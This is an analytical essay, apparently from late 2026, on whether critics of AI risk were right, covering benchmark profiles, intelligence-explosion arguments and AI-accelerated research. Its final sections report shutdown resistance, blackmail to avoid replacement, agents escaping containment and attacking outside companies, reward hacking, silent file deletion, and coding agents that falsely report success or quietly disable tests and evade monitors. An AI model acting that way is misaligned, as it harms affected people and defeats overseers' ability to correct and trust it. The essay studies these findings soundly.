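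This resembles the gradual overtaking that Felten expected, but the estimates are rough. The lab had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, so it had to add assumptions, such as that an expert is at least as good as a generalist at everything. Four of its ten runs settled on a different solution, which put the best models below the average person on fluid intelligence. The estimates also predate the autumn's high scores on ARC-AGI. The lab cautioned that the lead in science reflects breadth of recall more than ability to do research.

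### Easy questions that models get wrong

Averages can also hide a model's weakest spots. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published by Google researchers on 24 November, tests for them with 544 questions that most people find easy. (The lead author is Oran Kelly, not Kevin Kelly.) One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

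The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when the researchers required consistently correct answers over repeated tries and close variants of the same question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

Some of the drop from 97% to 86% comes from requiring four correct answers in a row. A model that errs at random 3% of the time will meet that requirement only 89% of the time (0.97^4), and people would also score lower under it. The researchers also chose questions that would make the models look bad. At least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had failed each original question, and reviewers kept a question only if failing it would seem absurd. So the exam doesn't measure how often models fail at easy tasks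 in general, but it does show that the failures cluster in one area and persist in models that do research mathematics.

*HumanSightBench* (2026), a test from the same month, supports the same conclusion. It contains 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people answer reliably, and the models tested on them showed consistent weaknesses.

The gap has been closing on text. SimpleBench is a set of more than 200 trick questions and everyday puzzles on which nine people averaged 83.7%. Its makers once wrote that everyday human reasoning "still surpasses" the best models and that the human average beat every model they had tested. They have since crossed out both statements.

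### Does being good at one thing make a mind worse at others?

Besides uneven abilities, Kelly needed a reason why the gaps could never all close, and he relied on trade-offs. In July 2017 the neuroscientist Erik Hoel tried to make this argument more rigorous in an essay now on The Intrinsic Perspective. He appealed to the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that an algorithm that does better than average on one class of problems must do worse on the rest.

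For example, suppose a program has to predict the next digit in strings of zeros and ones, and we test it on every possible string. Whatever rule it follows, it will be right exactly half the time, because for every string that continues with a zero there is an otherwise identical one that continues with a one. A program that does better than chance on strings that follow a pattern must therefore do worse than chance on strings that break it.

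But nobody needs a program that does well on every possible string, because almost all strings are noise and the problems people care about have structure. Hoel conceded that the theorems cover the whole space of possible problems, and he relied instead on a looser principle from evolution, that no organism is the fittest in every environment. A commenter replied that no theorem stops people from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. There may be a limit beyond which getting better at some problems means getting worse at others, but people could be far from it.

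The benchmark data count against Kelly and Hoel here, though not decisively. If strength in one ability usually meant weakness in another, models that were good at coding would tend to be bad at science. Instead, the correlations are strongly positive. A defender could answer that computing budgets have grown so fast that they hide the trade-offs, just as a family whose income doubles can spend more on both food and holidays. The Claude component may reflect a trade-off between models of similar size. But as long as budgets keep growing, a hidden trade-off doesn't stop models from improving at everything.

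Hoel later added a note saying that single agents now do well on many tasks, and that he expects human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime. He still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

The argument came up again in December 2025, between two of the most prominent people in the field. Yann LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He thought people were highly specialised and only felt that their intelligence was general. For example, he said "we suck" at chess because we can't remember enough of the possible moves.

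Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that the brain's design, like that of current AI models, could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He found it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all.

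LeCun and three co-authors replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They wrote that even if the brain could in theory compute anything, with finite time and memory it can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems. Kelly had made nearly the same point in 2017 about computers with infinite memory. Much of this dispute is about the word "general", which Hassabis used for what a mind could learn in principle and LeCun for what it can do in practice.

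LeCun and his co-authors accept Kelly's claim that neither people nor machines are general, but their paper does not help him on the practical question, because they still expect machines to surpass people at whatever matters. They want researchers to give up the goal of AGI and aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which could learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and could also do useful things that people can't. They think specialised systems will get there sooner than general ones.

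Goldfeder and colleagues' chess example also undermines Kelly's suggestion that people might already be at or near the maximum of intelligence. They observe that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest player ever, is bad at chess by the standard of an ordinary computer program. If human minds occupy one small corner of the space of possible minds, as Kelly himself believed, it would be a strange coincidence if they had also reached the limit on every dimension.

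### What is left of the objection

Kelly's claim that intelligence has no single scale has held up. One number summarises the abilities of language models surprisingly well, but not once people are included in the comparison, and the best models are still much better at proofs than at interpreting images. But Kelly was wrong to conclude that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. The phrase is clear when a machine outperforms people on every ability, and in other cases we can make it clear by saying which task we mean.

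Kelly's forecast that no one machine will do everything better than we do is correct so far. He set no date, so it remains undecided, and it gets weaker each time machines catch up with people at another task. He was wrong about the kind of AI that companies would build. He predicted hundreds of new kinds of mind, "none that will be general purpose", but the most widely used systems are single models that write software, translate, tutor and prove theorems. They are not general in LeCun's strict sense, but they are far more general than anything Kelly described.

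Machines' uneven abilities don't imply that they can't surpass people in dangerous ways, which is the claim that matters most for AI risk. Breaking into a company's network takes skill with code but not the ability to count coffee mugs, so Machine A is more than good enough for the job.

The best defence of Kelly is that average scores overstate what machines can do, because a strong ability can make up for a weak one in the average. Many jobs need several abilities at once, and one bad weakness can ruin the result. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried a version of its model in which a test requires all its skills together, but the calculation did not converge. Benchmarks may be the wrong place to look for this effect, since most test only a few skills at a time. Such weaknesses probably do slow the use of AI in ordinary jobs, where an assistant that misreads one chart in twenty needs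 supervision. They protect less well against misuse, because an attacker can try again after a failure or have a person read the chart.

The people who drew intelligence as a line were also mistaken, because a line implies that machines pass humans at a single moment, and that a machine better than our best mathematicians would have learned to read a clock long ago. Anyone who still expects this could take a model's silly mistakes as proof that its strengths aren't real.

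## Is an intelligence explosion implausible?

People who picture intelligence as a line often expect a machine that passes the human point to race ahead, because it could then improve itself. I. J. Good made this argument in 1965. Chollet put Good's passage at the start of his best-known essay against the idea, which is also available as Lifeboat Foundation's *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. The argument has five steps:

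1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need to make, as long as it is "docile enough" to explain how they can control it.

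The first three steps are sound, because Good's definition already includes the ability to design machines. The fourth depends on an assumption Good did not state, that each round of improvement is worth having and doesn't take much longer than the one before. If every new machine took twice as long to design as the last, the machines would keep getting better without anything like an explosion.

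### Chollet's essay

Chollet published his essay in November 2017, four months after his posts on the limits of deep learning. It circulates as both "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" and "The implausibility of intelligence explosion", and the milder title fits the argument better.

François Chollet first objected to the idea that engineers could improve intelligence on its own, as a "brain in jar". He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, and he said that children who grow up in the wild never acquire language. If a mind works only with a particular body, upbringing and set of problems, improving the brain alone would do little, just as speeding up one conveyor belt does little for a factory's output.

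Chollet also argued that most human ability lies in civilisation rather than in brains. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have learned one small language and never seen writing. People with extremely high IQs today don't take over the world or solve its great outstanding problems. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) similarly distinguishes an individual's intelligence from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems that includes the use of tools. Chollet concluded that civilisation as a whole would create superhuman AI, over centuries. He wrote that such an AI could not then develop one greater than itself, "no more than any of us can."

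Chollet's last argument was that the world is already full of systems that improve themselves. Robots help build better robots, empires use their conquests to conquer more, and investors reinvest their profits. He said such systems tend to improve at a steady rate or level off, because another part of the system becomes a bottleneck or a rival pushes back. He thought science was the closest comparison to a self-improving AI. The number of scientists had grown exponentially, yet physics had advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as in the fifty years before.

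Chollet had tried to explain this pattern five years earlier in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), which simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries of random value and difficulty. Researchers took turns to pick the most valuable set they had time for. On average, the first researcher earned 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet then imagined an AI that works faster after each discovery but whose discoveries become less valuable, and calculated that its rate of progress would fall towards zero.

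The model gets this result by assuming that the total value of all discoveries is limited. That is probably true, but it doesn't establish how much there is to find. Chollet advised readers to treat the model as something they had read "on a random blog", and conceded that progress could be exponential at first if there were enough big discoveries to make. That would be enough to support fears of an explosion, since few people who hold them think it would go on for ever.

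### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, answered the essay passage by passage that December in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. He said he was testing Chollet's arguments, not making the whole case for an explosion. He repeatedly asked why the same argument didn't prove that people can't be much smarter than chimpanzees, since chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings and have brains whose parts must work together.

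Yudkowsky compared ways of predicting coin tosses to show that one mind can be more general than another. One method, Laplace's rule, uses only the numbers of heads (M) and tails (N) so far, and gives the next toss a (M + 1) / (M + N + 2) chance of heads. After four heads in a row, that is 5/6. The rule can learn the bias of any coin, so it is more general than a program that always gives heads a 73% chance. But if heads and tails alternate perfectly for sixteen tosses, the rule still gives heads a 50% chance, while a person sees the pattern. No method beats the others on every possible sequence, but some do better across the kinds of sequence that occur in the real world. Yudkowsky saw no reason to think that people were the most general predictors possible.

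Eliezer Yudkowsky used DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero as an example of how little a machine might need from civilisation. People had built up their knowledge of Go over centuries, and the program passed them after three days of playing against itself. He thought Einstein and John von Neumann were weak evidence about the limits of intelligence because their brains were about the same size and design as everyone else's. He also pointed out that the chess champion Garry Kasparov had once beaten thousands of people who chose their moves together online, so a crowd doesn't always outperform one strong mind.

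Yudkowsky accepted that bottlenecks exist but thought Chollet exaggerated them. He guessed that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster, progress might be only 50 times faster because they would still have to wait for experiments. He thought processors 1,000 times faster would probably speed up progress by a factor of five at most. He broadly agreed that science had recently advanced at a constant rate but blamed human bureaucracies for this.

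Yudkowsky had the stronger argument about brains and bodies, but his answer on growth was weaker. Chollet had claimed that no complex real system grows exponentially. Yudkowsky cited world economic output, which does, but an economy that grows by about 3% every year isn't exploding. Longer-run history supports Yudkowsky better. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) recounts the economist Michael Kremer's finding that population and economic growth had sped up over the past million years, roughly in proportion to the number of people alive. More people had more ideas, which fed more people. That feedback weakened in the twentieth century, when richer families had fewer children, so the historical record contains both an acceleration and the kind of brake Chollet described.

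AlphaGo Zero was also an unusually favourable example. A computer can play millions of games of Go cheaply, and the rules always determine the winner, whereas testing an idea in AI research can take weeks on expensive machines.

Language models have since supported Chollet's premise that knowledge lies largely in civilisation rather than in individual brains, while weakening his conclusion. They learned mostly from human writing, but training puts a large part of that knowledge into a single file, and a company can run thousands of copies of it at once. No person could absorb that much, so the limits of individual geniuses are weak evidence about the limits of such a system.

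### Hanson and Thorstad

Robin Hanson, who had debated the subject with Yudkowsky on his blog since 2008, objected to the idea that one project would race ahead of everyone else. In his view, most useful innovations are small and come from many firms that copy, trade with and hire from one another, so improvements in AI would spread through the economy as other improvements have. He had no objection to the idea of rapid growth, and in a 2016 book he imagined an economy that doubled every month or so.

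This has held so far, with several companies building models of similar strength. The AI systems that now help with research belong to companies with thousands of employees, which is much closer to Hanson's picture than to a lone "seed AI", Yudkowsky's 1998 term for a program that starts the process by itself. But acceleration could change this, because if research ran ten times faster, a rival three months behind would be missing what used to be two and a half years of progress.

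*Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), by the philosopher David Thorstad, is the most careful academic critique. He argued that supporters of the hypothesis had not supplied the extraordinary evidence that a claim of such extraordinary growth needs. He also argued that good ideas become harder to find, citing evidence that doubling the density of computer chips now takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Any one slow step can hold back the whole process, and hardware has physical limits. Abilities also often grow much more slowly than the resources behind them. In chess, for example, exponentially more computing power has brought only steady gains in players' ratings.

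Thorstad was right that Good's argument is incomplete without evidence about rates. But ideas can get harder to find and still come fast enough for an intelligence explosion, depending on how much harder they get compared with how much faster AI researchers become.

### How long the next doubling takes

Economists frame this question using a number called *r*, which is how many times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort by people and machines. Software quality here means how much AI work a fixed set of computers can do.

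Each doubling of quality needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research effort as the last. If AI does the research, the same computers do twice as much research per day after each doubling, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Fifth doubling | First ten doublings together |
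|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 2.4 months | 26 months |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 20 months | 27 years |

Progress accelerates if the value is above 1, but if it is below 1, progress slows down even though machines do all the work. The calculation treats an AI's gains as extra workers of the same ability, so it would understate the effect if the AI also became cleverer.

With *r* at 1.5, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 29 months, which is impossible. Besides the limits of computers and data, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* identifies a less familiar obstacle, the time each round of improvement takes. If AI improves the way companies train models now, the gains from each round arrive only when the next model finishes training. Training time can shrink, but probably not to zero. Growth would then speed up for a while, settle at a fast but steady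 rate, and finally level off as the improvements ran out. This would still be dangerous if the steady rate produced ten years of progress in one year.

Nobody knows *r* for today's AI research. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated it at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, whose development is unusually well documented, and above 1 for image recognition. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a best guess of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That range includes values low enough for progress to fizzle out and values high enough for an intelligence explosion.

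Thorstad's chip example shows how the intuition can mislead. Chip density doubled about 21 times between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, while the number of researchers doubled about four times. That makes *r* roughly 5, even though each doubling of density took more researchers than the last. But chipmakers also needed increasingly expensive factories, so cheap AI labour alone would not have sustained the trend.

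AI research has a similar problem, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, a hundred times as much AI labour on the same machines would yield only ten times as much effective research. Progress would then accelerate only if *r* were above 2. At Davidson and Houlden's best guess of 1.2, each doubling would take about 1.26 times as long as the last.

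People who expect an explosion answer that better software lets researchers run more experiments with the same computing power. For example, if a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, they can run twice as many such experiments. Sceptics reply that the most informative experiments are close in size to the largest models, which keep growing. The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied the question in 2025 with data from four AI companies. In one version of their analysis, labour could easily replace computing power, but in another, which allowed for the growing size of leading models, it couldn't.

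### How much AI research AI does

The evidence about how much work AI already does is much better. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Until June, OpenAI's agents had worked fewer hours in total than its research staff. By mid-August they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

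In November, OpenAI published estimates that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing the code that runs finished models for users.

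These figures cover only the tasks researchers chose to hand over, and the mix of those tasks has been changing. OpenAI's September analysis also used an AI system to judge success and excluded sessions with unclear outcomes. People still choose the direction of research. High-level planning was a tiny part of what the agents wrote, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI still described people as central to AI development in November.

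There are also signs of a bottleneck. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post on LessWrong, pointed out that OpenAI researchers' use of AI had risen by about 900% since July while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. A shortage of computing power would explain this, but so might the security restrictions that OpenAI imposed on its research systems in July and August, after agents had compromised them. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other obstacles disappear.

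### Has research sped up?

More AI labour need not mean faster progress, so METR looked for faster progress directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

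METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the graph and preferred a less dramatic reading, with one large jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models and then progress still 1.63 times as fast as before.

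Outsiders can't check the strongest evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative. Anthropic's incentives are also mixed, since a fast pace impresses investors but alarms regulators. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). Using the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

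The forecasters were mostly surprised. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, estimated how much faster the researchers themselves must have become. Models improve through better software and more computing power for training. Growth in computing power hadn't sped up in the same way, so she inferred that software progress must be more than twice as fast as before, perhaps up to three times. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, this would take four to nine times as much labour. The easiest ideas are also gone, so she guessed that the true figure was about ten.

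Cotra saw support for her estimate in informal reports from Anthropic staff, who said AI sped them up about twelve times. These reports are weak evidence because people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up, which is partly why METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic report, found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

Her calculation partly supports both sides. It suggests that the bottlenecks are severe, since ten times as much labour only doubled the pace, and that labour must keep growing just to hold that pace. But AI labour can grow very quickly. Cotra argued that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

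It is less clear how far this holds beyond Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, METR gave two possible explanations for why its estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

OpenAI reported in September that many of its staff believed agents were meaningfully speeding up research, and that its figures were consistent with this. But it expected overall progress to lag behind the growth in code and experiments. The report gave no figure for the overall speed-up, so it can't confirm or contradict METR's estimate for Anthropic.

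Chollet wrote in 2017 that AIs would contribute to civilisation and that civilisation would use them to build better ones. This describes 2026 well. He also wrote that "better brains" would "not qualitatively affect" the pace. Anthropic's figures are evidence against that, but they can't refute it because they come from a single company and are partly secret. His central claim, that the feedback will never run away, is undecided.

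A doubled pace could be the start of an explosion or the one-off benefit of a very good tool. Over the next few years, a one-off benefit would leave progress at about the new speed, while an explosion would make each doubling quicker than the last, even if companies stopped adding computers. Because companies are adding computers quickly, even a further acceleration would be hard to interpret unless they published how much computing power their research used.

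## Would machines lack goals of their own and stay easy to switch off?

People would lose control of a fast-improving AI only if it did something they didn't want and they couldn't stop it. The critics gave four reasons to doubt this. Pinker and LeCun said the urge to dominate comes from evolution, so machines would lack it. Etzioni said people who feared AI were confusing intelligence with autonomy. Pinker also thought a system clever enough to be dangerous would not carry out an order in an absurdly literal way, and Cegłowski similarly doubted that a clever mind would have simple goals. Schmidt said people would notice the danger and turn the computers off.

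### The argument they were answering

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, and Bostrom in 2012, that a machine could resist its makers without malice or ambition. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very clever machine won't necessarily have humane goals. His instrumental convergence thesis is that the same few means, such as money, computers and staying switched on, make most final goals easier to reach.

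Stuart Russell's favourite example is a robot that fetches coffee, which it can't do if it has been switched off. Suppose it has a 90% chance of delivering the coffee if nobody interferes, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. It will then succeed 81% of the time. If it could secretly disable its switch, it would succeed 90% of the time. The same calculation applies to other goals, such as making paperclips or researching cancer. But if people who catch the robot tampering stop it for good, tampering improves its chances only when they would catch it less than 10% of the time. By this argument, a weak machine has little reason to resist because it would probably be caught, and a very capable one has more. A machine whose goals give enough weight to obedience has no reason to resist at all, and developers try to train machines like this.

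The general argument is weaker than it first looks. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to study agents whose desires are drawn at random. He found that they lean towards keeping their desires unchanged and towards choices that leave more options open, but he did not find the other tendencies on Bostrom's list. He concluded that the theory gives at best weak support to the fear of catastrophe. Arepo (2026), a self-described non-expert writing on LessWrong, goes further in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, arguing that people have defined the idea too vaguely for it to predict much and that armchair predictions of this kind have a poor record. That is a fair complaint about the sweeping versions, but engineers can check the narrower claim that systems trained to finish tasks will sometimes take whatever helps them finish.

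### Evolved drives

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) wrote that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He attributed despots and serial killers to the natural selection that shaped one species of primate, and accused the pessimists of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He asked why they never imagined AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate. LeCun made the same case most fully in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), an essay with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They wrote that AI never had to evolve and so never developed a survival instinct.

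Pinker's distinction between intelligence and goals is very close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Pinker used it to show that a clever machine need not want power, and Bostrom to show that it need not want what is good for us. Both conclusions follow. But Pinker's essay doesn't address the coffee robot, which tampers with its switch without wanting power for its own sake. According to a commenter on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, Russell later explained this to Pinker in a podcast debate, though the commenter mainly remembered Pinker's charge that people worried about AI were projecting a "will to power" onto software. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, an email exchange published by the writer Richard Hanania, Pinker said that only a clueless engineer would think it natural to build an AI to maximise its power, but the coffee robot argument doesn't require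 anyone to build such an AI.

The critics were right that machines have no evolved drives. However, language models learned from the writing of humans, who do have them, so a model with no instincts of its own can still respond as a threatened person might.

### Do models resist being shut down?

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of the non-profit Palisade Research gave models a series of simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would cause the computer to shut down. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. The number fell to 7 when the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown.

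Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the models were simply unsure which instruction took priority, since the researchers had also asked them to finish the problems. When the two made it clear that the shutdown came first, the models they tested stopped resisting. Palisade then tried clearer wording on more models. Some still interfered, in one case up to 97% of the time, and small changes to the prompt changed the rate a great deal.

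Resisting a shutdown in order to finish a task is what the coffee robot argument predicts. These results don't show that the models value their own survival, but the argument doesn't depend on that, since the coffee robot doesn't value survival either. Ordinary instructions remove most of the behaviour in most models, which is a better result than the people who made the argument had expected.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several companies. Each model managed a fictional firm's email, which revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

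Sceptics reply that a scenario like this invites role-play. Anthropic's staff planted a threat and a secret next to each other and closed off most other ways out, much like a thriller plot that leads to blackmail. This is a good reason not to treat 96% as a forecast of how models behave in offices. But one finding counts against the simplest version of the reply, that the model was only playing a part. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of runs when it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it stated that it was in a test. We would expect the reverse if it were only role-playing. This doesn't settle the matter, because what a model writes about its situation may not match whatever drives its behaviour.

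In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026), the safety lab Apollo Research reported that a Chinese model occasionally reasons about how its actions during training will shape later versions of itself, without being prompted or placed in a staged scenario. The model seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. This behavior matches the tendency to keep one's goals unchanged, the only tendency on Bostrom's original list that Gallow's theory supports.

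In 2015, LeCun said that most people who asked what would stop an AI from removing its own safeguards were not AI researchers, but AI researchers now ask that question as part of their jobs.

### Intelligence without autonomy

Etzioni, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, thought the dystopian picture was wrong because "it equates intelligence with autonomy" and assumes that a smart computer would create its own goals and have its own will. The post added that nobody would buy a self-driving car that had opinions or asked for a raise. Michael Littman of Brown University, also quoted there, worried about trading programs crashing the economy but thought it unrealistic that computers would suddenly wake up and turn on us.

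The commercial argument was half right. Companies don't sell machines that make demands for themselves, but customers will pay for software that works for hours without supervision, and AI companies now compete to sell it. A person gives such an agent its task, but the agent chooses the steps, and those steps caused the trouble in 2026.

In July, OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to the Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026). Weeks later, news came from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models, that agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models had attacked "real people and organizations" during its tests (Muncaster,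 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). These agents had also behaved deceptively, according to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. The institute has since listed both cases alongside similar ones at Anthropic and Meta, and the European Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about how they contain their models.

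In all of these cases, the testers had asked the agents only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes later tests of this behaviour in which a language model simulated the whole environment, so no action reached the real world. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The testers had turned off the filters that normally block such activity, so the results are better evidence of what the model tries to do than of what the public product would succeed in doing.

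Critics can respond to the incidents by pointing out that the testers asked the agents to hack something and that people built the environments that failed to contain them. This is roughly why Etzioni could argue in October that the OpenAI breakout might be human error. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, an interview by Lehmann (2026), Kaplan considers the incidents and still thinks the pessimists are wrong. Arepo objects to explaining the Hugging Face attack by instrumental convergence.

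Arepo has a point, because simpler explanations fit as well. The agents were trying to get the answers to a test, and we need not suppose they sought power to use later. An agent that gathered resources it had no immediate use for would be much stronger evidence for Bostrom's thesis.

Even so, Etzioni's objection has failed as a reason for dismissing the danger. He argued that the danger depended on machines with wills of their own. Nobody can yet test whether software could have free will, but a goal set by a person, some skill at hacking and poor judgement about limits were enough for these agents to attack companies. The harm so far, though, has been far smaller than the pessimists fear.

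### Would a clever machine follow orders stupidly?

Pinker argued that a system like the one in the paperclip story, which pursues one goal and ignores all others, would be "artificially stupid" rather than artificially intelligent. No technologically sophisticated society, he wrote, would invent such a thing and give it power. The passage is reprinted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* In a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, Cegłowski doubted that a complex mind would have a simple motive. He suggested that a real paperclip maximiser might spend its time writing poems about paperclips, and he recalled a brilliant roommate who had no ambition except to play computer games.

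Bostrom had partly anticipated Pinker. In *Superintelligence* he wrote that an AI might well understand that its programmers had meant something else but would still pursue the goal they had given it. Commenters on the LessWrong thread *Varieties of Doom* dispute whether he expected that understanding to come early, while developers could still use it to shape the system's goals, or only once the system was already superintelligent.

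The critics have gained most from the timing, because large language models understand what people mean before they are capable of anything very dangerous. A model told to make as many paperclips as possible will probably respond by asking about the budget. Marvin Minsky once imagined a machine that was told to settle the Riemann hypothesis and turned the world's resources into computers to do it. The hypothesis was proved in November 2026 with the help of AI, and the proof did not require anything like that.

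However, a model can understand an instruction without following it. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model when it passes an automatic check for success. If a shortcut also passes the check, training reinforces the shortcut, which engineers call reward hacking. The science writer Michael Chorost, quoted by Scientific American, thought an AI that wanted anything would live in a world of rewards and punishments, including punishments from us for behaving badly. He was right about the rewards, but models also learn to cheat from them.

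Gray Swan, a security startup, began publishing cheating rates for AI agents in December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant. One agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. This is the paperclip story on a very small scale, because the agent achieved one goal at the expense of another that any colleague would have considered.

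The scores in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* are the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The cheating test covers 20 models, including these:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
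| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A low average can hide a reliable weakness, since a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. A low score could also mean that a model recognises tests. Still, the rates vary widely, and two of the most capable models in the table have some of the lowest, so cheating is not an inevitable result of making models more capable. That supports the critics who trusted ordinary engineering. The rates at the bottom of the table count against Pinker, because large companies built and sold systems that pursue a score at the expense of what the user wanted.

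Results from real work are less alarming than the worst of these scores but harder to dismiss as artificial. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real coding sessions, found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2% of sessions and evading their monitors in roughly another 2%. In some of these sessions, the agent reasoned that it should not disable a test and then quietly did so, which shows that it understood what its user wanted.

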